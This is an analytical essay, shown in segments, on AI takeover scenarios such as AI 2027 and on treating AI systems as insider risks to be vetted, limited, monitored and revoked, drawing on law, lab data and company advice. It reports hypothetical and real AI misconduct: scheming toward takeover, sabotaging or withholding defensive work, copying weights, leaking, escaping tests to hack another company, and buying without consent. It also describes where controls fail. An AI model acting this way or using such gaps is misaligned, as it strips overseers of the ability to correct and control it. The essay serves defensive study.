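| Early 2030 | Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live | Uses its role |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with pathogens and drones | Uses force |

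Until the final attack in *AI 2027*, the AI seldom needs to do anything a firewall could stop. Agent-4 stays in its datacenter rather than trying to escape, because it can expect more responsibility if it appears aligned. *AI 2027* says its story doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion and would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

In the break-in that AI 2027 describes in most detail, the thieves are human. Chinese spies steal the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, in February 2027 by taking fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. Even these outside attackers use an OpenBrain employee's administrator credentials.

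The race ending supports the claim that an AI could gain power by appointment, but it doesn't show that appointment alone is enough for a lasting takeover. Humans can usually revoke an appointment, so the argument also needs the premise that nobody revokes it in time. Kokotajlo and his coauthors accept this. In December 2027, Agent-5 holds off on an open coup because humans could probably still shut it down. AI 2027 describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

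In the story, people have about four months, from September through December, to remove a system that is plotting against them. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that someone finds convincing evidence and the company acts on it. The AI's chance of keeping its position for all four months would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the dangerous period lasted two years, the chance would be 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

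Those figures assume that each month brings a fresh chance of exposure, but people can also become complacent over time. If a long record of good service cut the monthly chance to 2%, the AI would have about a 62% chance of keeping its position for two years. *AI 2027* describes this complacency. Every month without a disaster makes the remaining skeptics look more foolish, even though the AI has good reason to avoid causing one.

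### How the authors have revised their timelines

The pace of AI progress affects how much time people would have to revoke an appointment. When the scenario "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were later. Three months after publication, they pushed their forecast for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half.

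In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than within 2027, which would give human overseers considerably more time.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, though it said the prediction that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize computing power appeared to be wrong.

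The largest change came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, this is an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers with no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

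This strengthens the scenario's claims about speed, but not its claims that the resulting AI will scheme or that a committee will vote to keep it. If such an AI did appear, though, its overseers might have only months to act, as in the story.

### Would anyone notice the bad work?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, made the strongest objection to relying on outside defenses. In *AI 2027*, AIs would develop new defensive technology, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a device would block the takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Buterin hopes for a wearable device that prints and injects medicines to protect its owner from any infection. Kokotajlo similarly argued that if the only AIs able to develop it were misaligned, they would sabotage it.

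Demski is right about new inventions in a world where one coalition controls all the best AIs. His argument is weaker for much of what Buterin proposes, because people already know how to filter air and disinfect it with ultraviolet light. A building manager can test a filter with a particle counter no matter who designed it. A bad vaccine would be harder to catch, and a deliberate flaw in a large program harder still.

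Demski also argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could think of. That may be true, but it counts against safeguards inside the laboratory as much as those outside, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. It is a reason not to build such an AI before solving alignment.

His coalition might not form if several companies stayed close together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. The group considered such a race a reasonable extrapolation from the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. Kokotajlo had written that he would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected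 the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months. Demski doubted that even hundreds of companies would help much if they all used similar methods and data.

Tom Davidson asked whether an AI could withhold good ideas without being detected. He proposed that OpenBrain ask its AI for the fifty most promising ways to speed up defensive technology, and separately ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI to stop withholding ideas.

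The comparison can reveal only missing ideas that humans can think of. That is still useful for Buterin's program, since humans wrote the list of defenses he wants. But the comparison wouldn't catch an AI that named all fifty ideas and then did careless work on the most important one. So Davidson has the stronger argument about detecting omissions, but his remedy is less convincing. In *AI 2027*, quick retraining removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. If OpenBrain corrected an AI after every suspicious omission, the AI might learn to leave out only ideas that the experts would also miss.

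Kokotajlo replied that people would not agree on what the gap meant. He compared OpenBrain's staff to the public watching OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best things OpenAI might do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and quite plausibly the company is doing none of them. This doesn't cause a scandal because people disagree about what OpenAI should do. He thought staff would likewise be unable to tell an AI that was behaving reasonably, if not quite as they wished, from one that was plotting against them. Some would conclude that it was plotting, but they couldn't persuade enough colleagues.

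This is a plausible prediction about companies under pressure. In his scenario, each anomaly could have an innocent explanation, a competitor is two months behind, and the people voting would lose power by slowing down. The analogy is weaker as an account of what staff could do. A company can erase an AI's memory and ask it the same question again, which the public can't do with OpenAI. *AI 2027* itself describes researchers comparing a model's answers to differently framed versions of one question.

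Lukas Finnveden also objected to the analogy. He thought a whole company confronting its own AI was more like the US government and most of civil society jointly pressing OpenAI than like a few nonprofits complaining. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain supported defensive technology and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and perhaps a few worried junior employees.

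Given that concession, the remaining dispute is about whether the leaders are willing to look. Davidson showed how a suspicious company might catch its AI doing bad work, and Kokotajlo gave good reasons to expect a trusting company not to try. Davidson himself thought OpenBrain was unlikely to try. But a company can make such comparisons routine without being suspicious, just as it can order an audit without suspecting its accountant. The comparisons would have to start early, while human experts can still write a list worth comparing with the AI's.

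## The case for vetting and limiting AI systems as insiders

Institutions audit accountants whom nobody suspects because they have learned, often at great expense, that they can't tell in advance which trusted employee will do harm. So they check people before trusting them, limit what each person can do alone, and keep the power to withdraw access. Pistillo and colleagues want to extend these methods to AI. An institution that did so could ask how much damage its AI could do if it were misaligned, instead of whether it is aligned, which is harder to answer.

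### Four methods and the failures behind them

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. The US government did not apply it to Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. She was authorized to read diplomatic cables from embassies around the world, though most of the cables were irrelevant to her work, and in 2010 she sent about 250,000 of them to WikiLeaks. The State Department then disconnected its cable database from the military's network. The government had broadened access deliberately after investigators blamed the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly on agencies that kept information from each other.

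Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson run both its trading desk in Singapore and the office that settled and recorded the desk's trades. This allowed him to hide his losses in an account he controlled. In 1994, the bank's own auditors recommended splitting the two jobs, but Barings didn't do it in time. It collapsed in early 1995 with losses of more than £800 million.

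Access is revocable if the institution can take it back quickly without the insider's cooperation. San Francisco couldn't do this in 2008, when its principal network engineer, Terry Childs, refused to give his managers the passwords to the city's fiber-optic network. Nobody else had them. The network kept running, but the city couldn't administer it until Childs, by then in jail, gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom nearly two weeks later.

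Zero trust, as described in NIST Special Publication 800-207, grants users and devices no trust just for being inside a network. The system decides on each request separately, based on who is asking, what device they are using and what they are asking for. Google rebuilt its internal systems along these lines after hackers based in China broke into its network in 2009, so an employee at headquarters goes through the same checks as one in a café. SC Media, a trade publication, has published advice to apply zero-trust principles to AI agents, starting with an inventory of where each agent runs and what data it reads or writes.

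The furniture maker whose agent paid a false $40,000 invoice could use all four methods.

| Method | What the furniture maker could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Let the agent pay approved suppliers, but not add suppliers or change their bank details | The agent overpays an approved supplier |
| Separation of duties | Have an employee phone each new supplier, using a number that didn't come from the agent | The employee is busy and skips the call |
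| Revocable access | Give the agent its own credentials, which the finance director can cancel in minutes | Nobody else remembers how to pay the bills |
| Zero trust | Check the agent's identity and permissions whenever it contacts another system, such as payroll | The agent passes every check for payments it may make |

Zero trust helps mainly when an agent tries to reach something beyond its permissions. Least privilege and separation of duties matter more for the false invoice because they determine what the agent is allowed to do. Revocation is the easiest of the four to set up, though it may also be the easiest to lose. If a company has let its last bookkeeper go, canceling the agent's credentials would leave no one to pay its suppliers.

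### Limits that don't depend on the AI's goals

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), turns least privilege into a procedure for AI. It starts from the fact that researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. Even the companies' warning thresholds for AI research differ. Anthropic's first threshold was met if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was met if AI had already sped up AI development substantially. The *Playbook* therefore concentrates on three things that people can decide without resolving these disagreements.

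An AI's deployment context is where it works and what job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive poses little danger, while one that helps select targets for the same military poses a great deal. The *Playbook* calls a context high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread faster than people could respond. It names critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, it recommends refusing to deploy AI whatever the benefits.

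The other two are affordances and permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions determine which actions the AI may take with it. An AI might have permission to read posts on a social media site, for example, but not to publish any. For each affordance, the deployer should ask whether the task requires it and what else the AI could do with it. The ability to open cloud accounts and manage credentials, for instance, may look routine but needs extra caution, because an AI could use it to assign itself more computing power or widen its own privileges.

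The deployer should also consider whether an AI could persuade an uninformed user to grant it more access. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, where the AI gains most of its access because people come to value its advice.

One of the *Playbook*'s cases shows why restricting an AI system's permissions is more reliable than instructing it. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask for consent before buying anything. When a user told it only to find the cheapest option, it made the purchase without asking. The training failed, but a payment service that required the user's confirmation would have stopped the sale. Stix and colleagues class this as a "deviation", a small harm that people can easily contain, rather than as loss of control.

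They also see the limits they propose mainly as protection for the near future. As AI systems improve and employers find more uses for them, they think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access, or could get enough, to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They argue that most paths from there end badly unless people keep adding safeguards, such as testing and emergency plans. This analysis is theoretical, and they don't assign probabilities to the possible futures it describes.

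### Vetting an AI for a government post

In their June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues apply the official definition of insider risk to AI models. To show that models have authorized access, they point to models already working on classified networks and in military planning. They note that access can include a "special understanding" of an organization, which an AI would gain by scanning an agency's computers for weaknesses.

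Some harmful behavior that researchers have seen from AI models in experiments resembles the offenses in insider-threat manuals. A model that secretly reported its employer's conduct to the press would be responsible for a leak if the information was classified. One that copied its own weights out of an agency might be committing theft of government property. A model could also cause a "spill", an accidental disclosure, through an ordinary mistake. However, behavior in artificial tests doesn't necessarily predict behavior on the job.

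Pistillo and colleagues trace the gap in coverage to rules written with people in mind: section 951 of the 2017 defense authorization act, Defense Department instruction 5205.16, and the rules for contractors who handle classified information. If an AI model sent secret files to a journalist, officials could presumably investigate a software failure, but the programs meant to spot a harmful insider early might not apply. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that an AI model may therefore pose a higher risk than an employee with the same access.

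Federal agencies already review software before they let it onto their networks, which narrows the gap in vetting AI systems. But that review mostly looks for security flaws, not misuse of access. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want agencies to keep checking a model's reliability for as long as they use it, not just when they buy or install it.

They recommend three measures:

1. Test each model under adversarial conditions that resemble its actual job, to learn whether it can and will misuse its access.
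2. Monitor it continuously once it starts work, and report and block harmful actions promptly.
3. Add controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the testing and monitoring, and keep strengthening them.

Each of these safeguards has a human counterpart. The US government judges applicants for security clearances against a common set of guidelines, checks cleared staff continuously under the Trusted Workforce 2.0 program, and monitors what users do on classified networks.

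Pistillo and colleagues also propose that agencies define in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, with set procedures for containing it, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. This may be their most useful idea, because it addresses Kokotajlo's worry that colleagues would argue over every anomaly until it was too late. With a rule written a year earlier, OpenBrain's committee would only have had to decide whether the AI had broken it. The committee could have changed the rule, but it would have had to do so openly.

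The paper overstates the success of the human programs it wants to copy. It says the government has "successfully" dealt with insider threats from its own staff, yet several of its examples are famous failures. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years. Edward Snowden took documents from the National Security Agency after the government adopted its insider-threat policy in November 2012. An equally good program for AI would catch some harmful models and miss others, so the controls in the third recommendation matter most.

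In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a May 2025 commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer acknowledge that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them. Practitioners struggle to recognize the early signs of a harmful employee, and they know even less about what to look for in an AI. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because an AI can take in more information about how it might get caught.

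Martin and Mercer's framework is simple and would suit a private company as well as a ministry. It includes "pre-trust" measures, such as screening, before the institution grants access and "in-trust" measures, such as continued checks, afterwards. Both depend on "foundations" such as governance and risk management, so in practice somebody has to be responsible for the whole system. Martin and Mercer complained that security staff were mostly not thinking about AI and that AI experts were mostly not thinking about insiders. They had little evidence to show either group, and the one recent case they mentioned was a robot that had "kidnapped" twelve other robots.

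### Microsoft's advice to its customers

By the autumn of 2026, the chief executive of Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of AI to businesses, was also advising companies to treat models as insider risks (Nadella, 2026, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*). The advice applies whether or not the models are malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company may buy its AI from a supplier, but it should decide for itself what the AI can access, and it remains responsible whatever assurances the supplier gives.

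The controls must therefore be outside the model. Nadella traces this to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Operator was trained to ask before buying, which was a control inside the model.

Several of his other principles restate the old methods. No model should check its own work, which is separation of duties. An authorized person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task, which is revocable access. He also wants a readable, tamper-proof record of every meaningful action, and prompt disclosure of control failures so that other companies can learn from them.

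On October 19, nine days after the essay, Microsoft announced products in line with it on the company's security blog, in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). The products assess the risk of each agent and can block it from making changes, require a human to step in, or shut it down, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026) reports that Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, said frontier models "cannot be trusted" because their training rewards results and doesn't optimize for an organization's norms or judgment.

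Microsoft also recommends "Guardian Agents", AI systems that oversee other AI systems. This is slightly at odds with Nadella's essay, where he encourages companies to use models to test each other but warns that companies can end up with one opaque model overseeing another.

Microsoft sells both the agents and the tools that restrain them, so it has an obvious interest in this advice. Other advocates have similar interests. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most for AI security. Permission frameworks for AI agents ranked third, behind a national strategy to deter other states from theft and sabotage, and better sharing of information about incidents. The paper discloses that one author cofounded a company that makes oversight tools for agents. Independent reviewers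 who knew about the authors' interests checked the paper, which helps, but a ranking of priorities can't show how many incidents the controls would prevent.

Nadella repeated the advice in November to an audience at an Australian bank, saying that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that banks solved this problem for people long ago. They don't give a brilliant analyst signing rights on the treasury account, because ability and authority are separate questions. Neely thinks most companies settle both questions with a single click when they install an AI, and keep no register of what they have delegated. He gives no figures for this, but any company can check whether it has such a register.

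### What the law requires inside AI companies

Most employers are still only advised to vet and limit AI systems, but lawmakers have imposed legal duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

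Several duties apply to models that the public has never seen. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets them out.

| Duty | Timing | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and from a model that circumvents oversight | Review at least once a year | The public, with some redactions |
| Summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
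| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclose incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The framework must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". This partly addresses METR's complaint that safety policies concentrate on release. But SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a new model only internally doesn't have to issue the public report required before deployment.

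California's SB 53 sets high thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify in some other way, for example because the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the company Hugging Face.

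Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the changes made the internal-use assessments confidential and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top category.

SB 53 also leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It doesn't limit the permissions a company may give its own models, and it places no duties on a bank or ministry that uses someone else's model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), defends this approach as a way to gather evidence in a field that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims.

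How much the government can check is still unsettled. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, and kill switches. The federal government could undo some of this work. A Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, and a June proposal in Congress would override state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

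New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has also passed a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws and California's SB 53 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An institution that can't revoke an AI's access would come close to meeting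 that definition.

The EU's disclosures go directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) points out, whereas California makes companies publish most of theirs. But California also keeps assessments of internal use out of public view. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so a company that used a model only for its own research could argue that the Act's duties don't apply yet. The most worrying case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* is a model used this way.

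In that report, Stix and colleagues proposed stricter rules that companies would adopt voluntarily. Staff would get access to a powerful internal model only if they needed it, and perhaps only with a security clearance. A board would oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team would supervise it day to day. Before internal use began, the company would give selected staff and government agencies a document describing the model's abilities and safeguards. The proposal is much closer to an insider program than anything in SB 53.

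### Where the comparison with employees strains

The *Playbook* concedes that tight permissions make an AI less useful, but how much less depends on the job. Suppose the furniture maker receives 1,000 invoices a month, 50 of them from new suppliers, and an employee needs ten minutes to check each of those 50. Separation of duties then takes about eight hours a month, which is a small amount of work to protect against losing $40,000. A programming agent might take 5,000 small actions in a day, and a human would need more than 83 hours to approve them at one minute each. A company could instead require approval only for consequential steps, such as putting new code into use, and let the agent work freely on a copy until then.

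Limits on access are weakest in AI research, the area that worries Kokotajlo most, because the agent's useful work there is itself the dangerous part. A model can't improve the way its company trains the next model without permission to change the training code. The company can require human approval for each change, but approval will be a weaker safeguard as the changes get harder to understand.

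Another objection is that human vetting relies on a person's history and motives. Investigators ask applicants for clearances about their debts, foreign relatives and drinking habits, and people with clearances know that they could go to prison. None of this carries over to an AI. An update can also change a model's behavior overnight, so earlier vetting no longer applies even though the agent keeps the same name and credentials.

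Vetting an AI has to rely on testing and experience instead of biography. One advantage is that an employer can put an AI through the same situation thousands of times, which no human applicant would tolerate. If an agent makes 30,000 payments and none is fraudulent, a standard statistical rule puts its true fraud rate below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But that holds only if future payments resemble past ones, and it means little if the AI is scheming. A good record is therefore a much stronger reason to trust an AI with more of the same work than to promote it.

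Removing an untrustworthy AI model can also disrupt a company far more than dismissing a dishonest clerk. If the model does half the company's work, revoking its access stops that work, and other firms that use the model may face the same choice that week. The prospect of such widespread disruption gives managers a strong reason to explain away evidence of a problem. Nadella's advice never to depend on a single model for an important outcome would help, provided that the company keeps a second model ready to take over.

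The hardest objection to answer is that competition rewards loose permissions, since a firm that lets its agents act without waiting for approval will often work faster than one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on who bears the harm when things go wrong. A bank that gives an agent too much authority loses its own money, and its auditors and regulators will ask why, so it has reasons to be careful even when its rivals aren't. An AI company racing to automate its research would gain most of the benefit from loose permissions, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone else. If only one such company restricted its models, it might fall behind. A legal minimum level of restriction for all of them would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies subject to the law.

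## How much access AI systems hold in firms, laboratories and governments

Whether anyone needs such limits yet depends on what employers already let AI systems do, which most adoption figures don't measure. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more in February 2026, but that total doesn't distinguish people whose AI drafts memos from those whose AI pays suppliers.

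### Four levels of authority

An institution can give an AI system one of four levels of authority over each kind of action. The furniture maker's invoice agent could hold any of them.

| Level | What the AI may do | At the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | See information without changing anything | Reads invoices and purchase orders |
| Proposing | Suggest or draft something that a person then carries out | Lists invoices to pay, and a clerk enters the payments |
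| Acting with approval | Prepare an action that takes effect once a person approves it | Sets up a payment, and a clerk releases it |
| Acting alone | Act without anyone approving the action first | Pays a known supplier up to the $25,000 limit |

Even when an AI acts alone, people may have set limits beforehand and may check its work afterwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents, uses "autonomy" in nearly the same sense as "acts alone" here, to mean automation with no human in the loop rather than a will of the system's own.

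One system can have different levels of access for different actions. The furniture maker's agent can pay known suppliers without approval but needs approval for its first payments to a new one. Even a low level of access can be enough to do great harm. Chelsea Manning needed only permission to read the diplomatic cables and a way to copy them. Approval can also become a formality, as when a clerk releases 300 payments an hour without opening any of them and so in practice lets the agent act alone.

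### AI laboratories

AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, so AI is acting with approval on a very large scale. But AI's share of the code is a poor measure of how much people still direct the work, because an AI can write every line of a change while an engineer tells it what to try next. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The other 12% or so needed no such help, though an engineer may still have reviewed them before they took effect.

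Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe one case of approval in detail in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*. They let Google's Gemini 4 Argon model work unattended for 11 hours to speed up one of the company's open-source projects. In the morning they had six optimizations to consider. They rejected four and shipped two, which cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the software load faster. Nobody supervised the work overnight, but the four rejections show that the reviewers were reading the changes.

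DeepMind appears to have gone further with computing power. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google's Gemini models, disclosed that AI agents now control part of the laboratory's computing budget. The agents decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model and carry them out. This may be the clearest public case of a laboratory letting AI act alone with something valuable, since computing power costs money and an AI would need it to build a successor. DeepMind hasn't disclosed how large a share the agents control.

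Kavukcuoglu has also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October, but much of the apparent conflict is a difference in wording. The newspaper describes the approach as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Google's report also found that AI was automating some parts of research while humans remained involved.

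In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). With an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per workday, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would be about $150,000 over 250 working days.

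The agents still depend on people for much of this work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, similarly describes an industry in which agents write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people choose the priorities and judge the results.

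OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that a company can take access back without stopping its research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. In August, it confined its Astra model to more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Shifting work to other models would be much harder if all the company's models shared the same fault.

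### A billion decisions a month

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on supervision. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Campbell (2026) reports the main result in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

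The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26% in August. AI "leads" work if it does most of it from high-level instructions while humans only supervise. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how people and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator grade the degree of automation. Using Claude to judge how much Claude does could bias the result in either direction.

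Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Software checks the agents' actions before they run, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

A billion decisions a month is about 370 every second, so people can have individually approved at most a small fraction of them. Claude mostly takes single actions without human approval, supervised by software, while people remain in charge of whole projects. A company can truthfully report whichever description sounds better. Which one matters depends on the danger, because an agent can leak a file in one action but would probably need many actions, over weeks, to steer a research program toward its own ends.

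Anthropic's figures for the share of its code that Claude writes range from 80% to more than 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the company's bottleneck.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would make its figures much easier to trust.

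### Governments

Pistillo and colleagues cite a Department of War figure of more than 1.3 million users for GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform. The department has roughly three million military and civilian staff, so more than four in ten may have used it. The Marine Corps has made GenAI.mil its standard AI platform, and the Navy uses it for controlled unclassified information.

The count of 1.3 million users is mostly evidence that AI is reading and proposing, because it includes people like a captain who asks a chatbot to summarize a regulation. The agents are more important. Staff can create their own on GenAI.mil, and the department has authorized these agents to work at Impact Level 5, with its most sensitive unclassified data. Other AI models run on classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. But an impact level determines which data an AI may reach, not what actions it may take, so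 an agent cleared for Level 5 might only summarize maintenance records, or it might order the spare parts.

The department's data has also reportedly gone into fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized material. An administrator can't easily revoke this form of access, because canceling a model's login to a database doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

An AI system's authority is hardest to judge in military targeting. Pistillo and colleagues cite press and think-tank reports that systems containing AI identify and rank targets in real time during live operations. If an officer decides whether to strike, the AI only proposes targets, but an officer with fifty proposals to review in an hour would have 72 seconds for each and would probably rely heavily on the AI's ranking. Pistillo and colleagues favor stricter rules for these systems and rely on official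 announcements and news reports, so their memorandum is better evidence that the deployments exist than of how much freedom the AI has.

Other governments have deployed AI. In late 2024, Britain gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a three-month trial, mainly for reading and drafting. Albania announced a much larger role for AI in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named a system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would take over decisions on government contracts. His government didn't explain at the time how humans would oversee it. Diella would have authority over both money and decisions if it chose the winning bidders itself, but very little if it only announced choices made by officials.

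### Businesses

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures are a rough upper limit on the share of businesses that have put an AI agent in charge of tasks such as payments.

Agents seem to be much more common inside the companies that make them than elsewhere. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses its agent Codex, but The Next Web reports that outside data cited by the company puts usage at only about 17% among organizations and under 1% among individuals. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June.

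OpenAI's lawyers, recruiters and finance staff mostly switched from chatbots to Codex around April 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. The average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex. These departments handle contracts, salaries and budgets, so the agent may be reading sensitive material. However, the 85% figure measures the volume of text, not what the agent is permitted to do, and an agent could draft every financial report without being able to transfer money.

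eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that businesses automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude in Anthropic's 2025 data. "Automated" here means that they handed over a task instead of working through it with the AI, though a person may still have approved the result.

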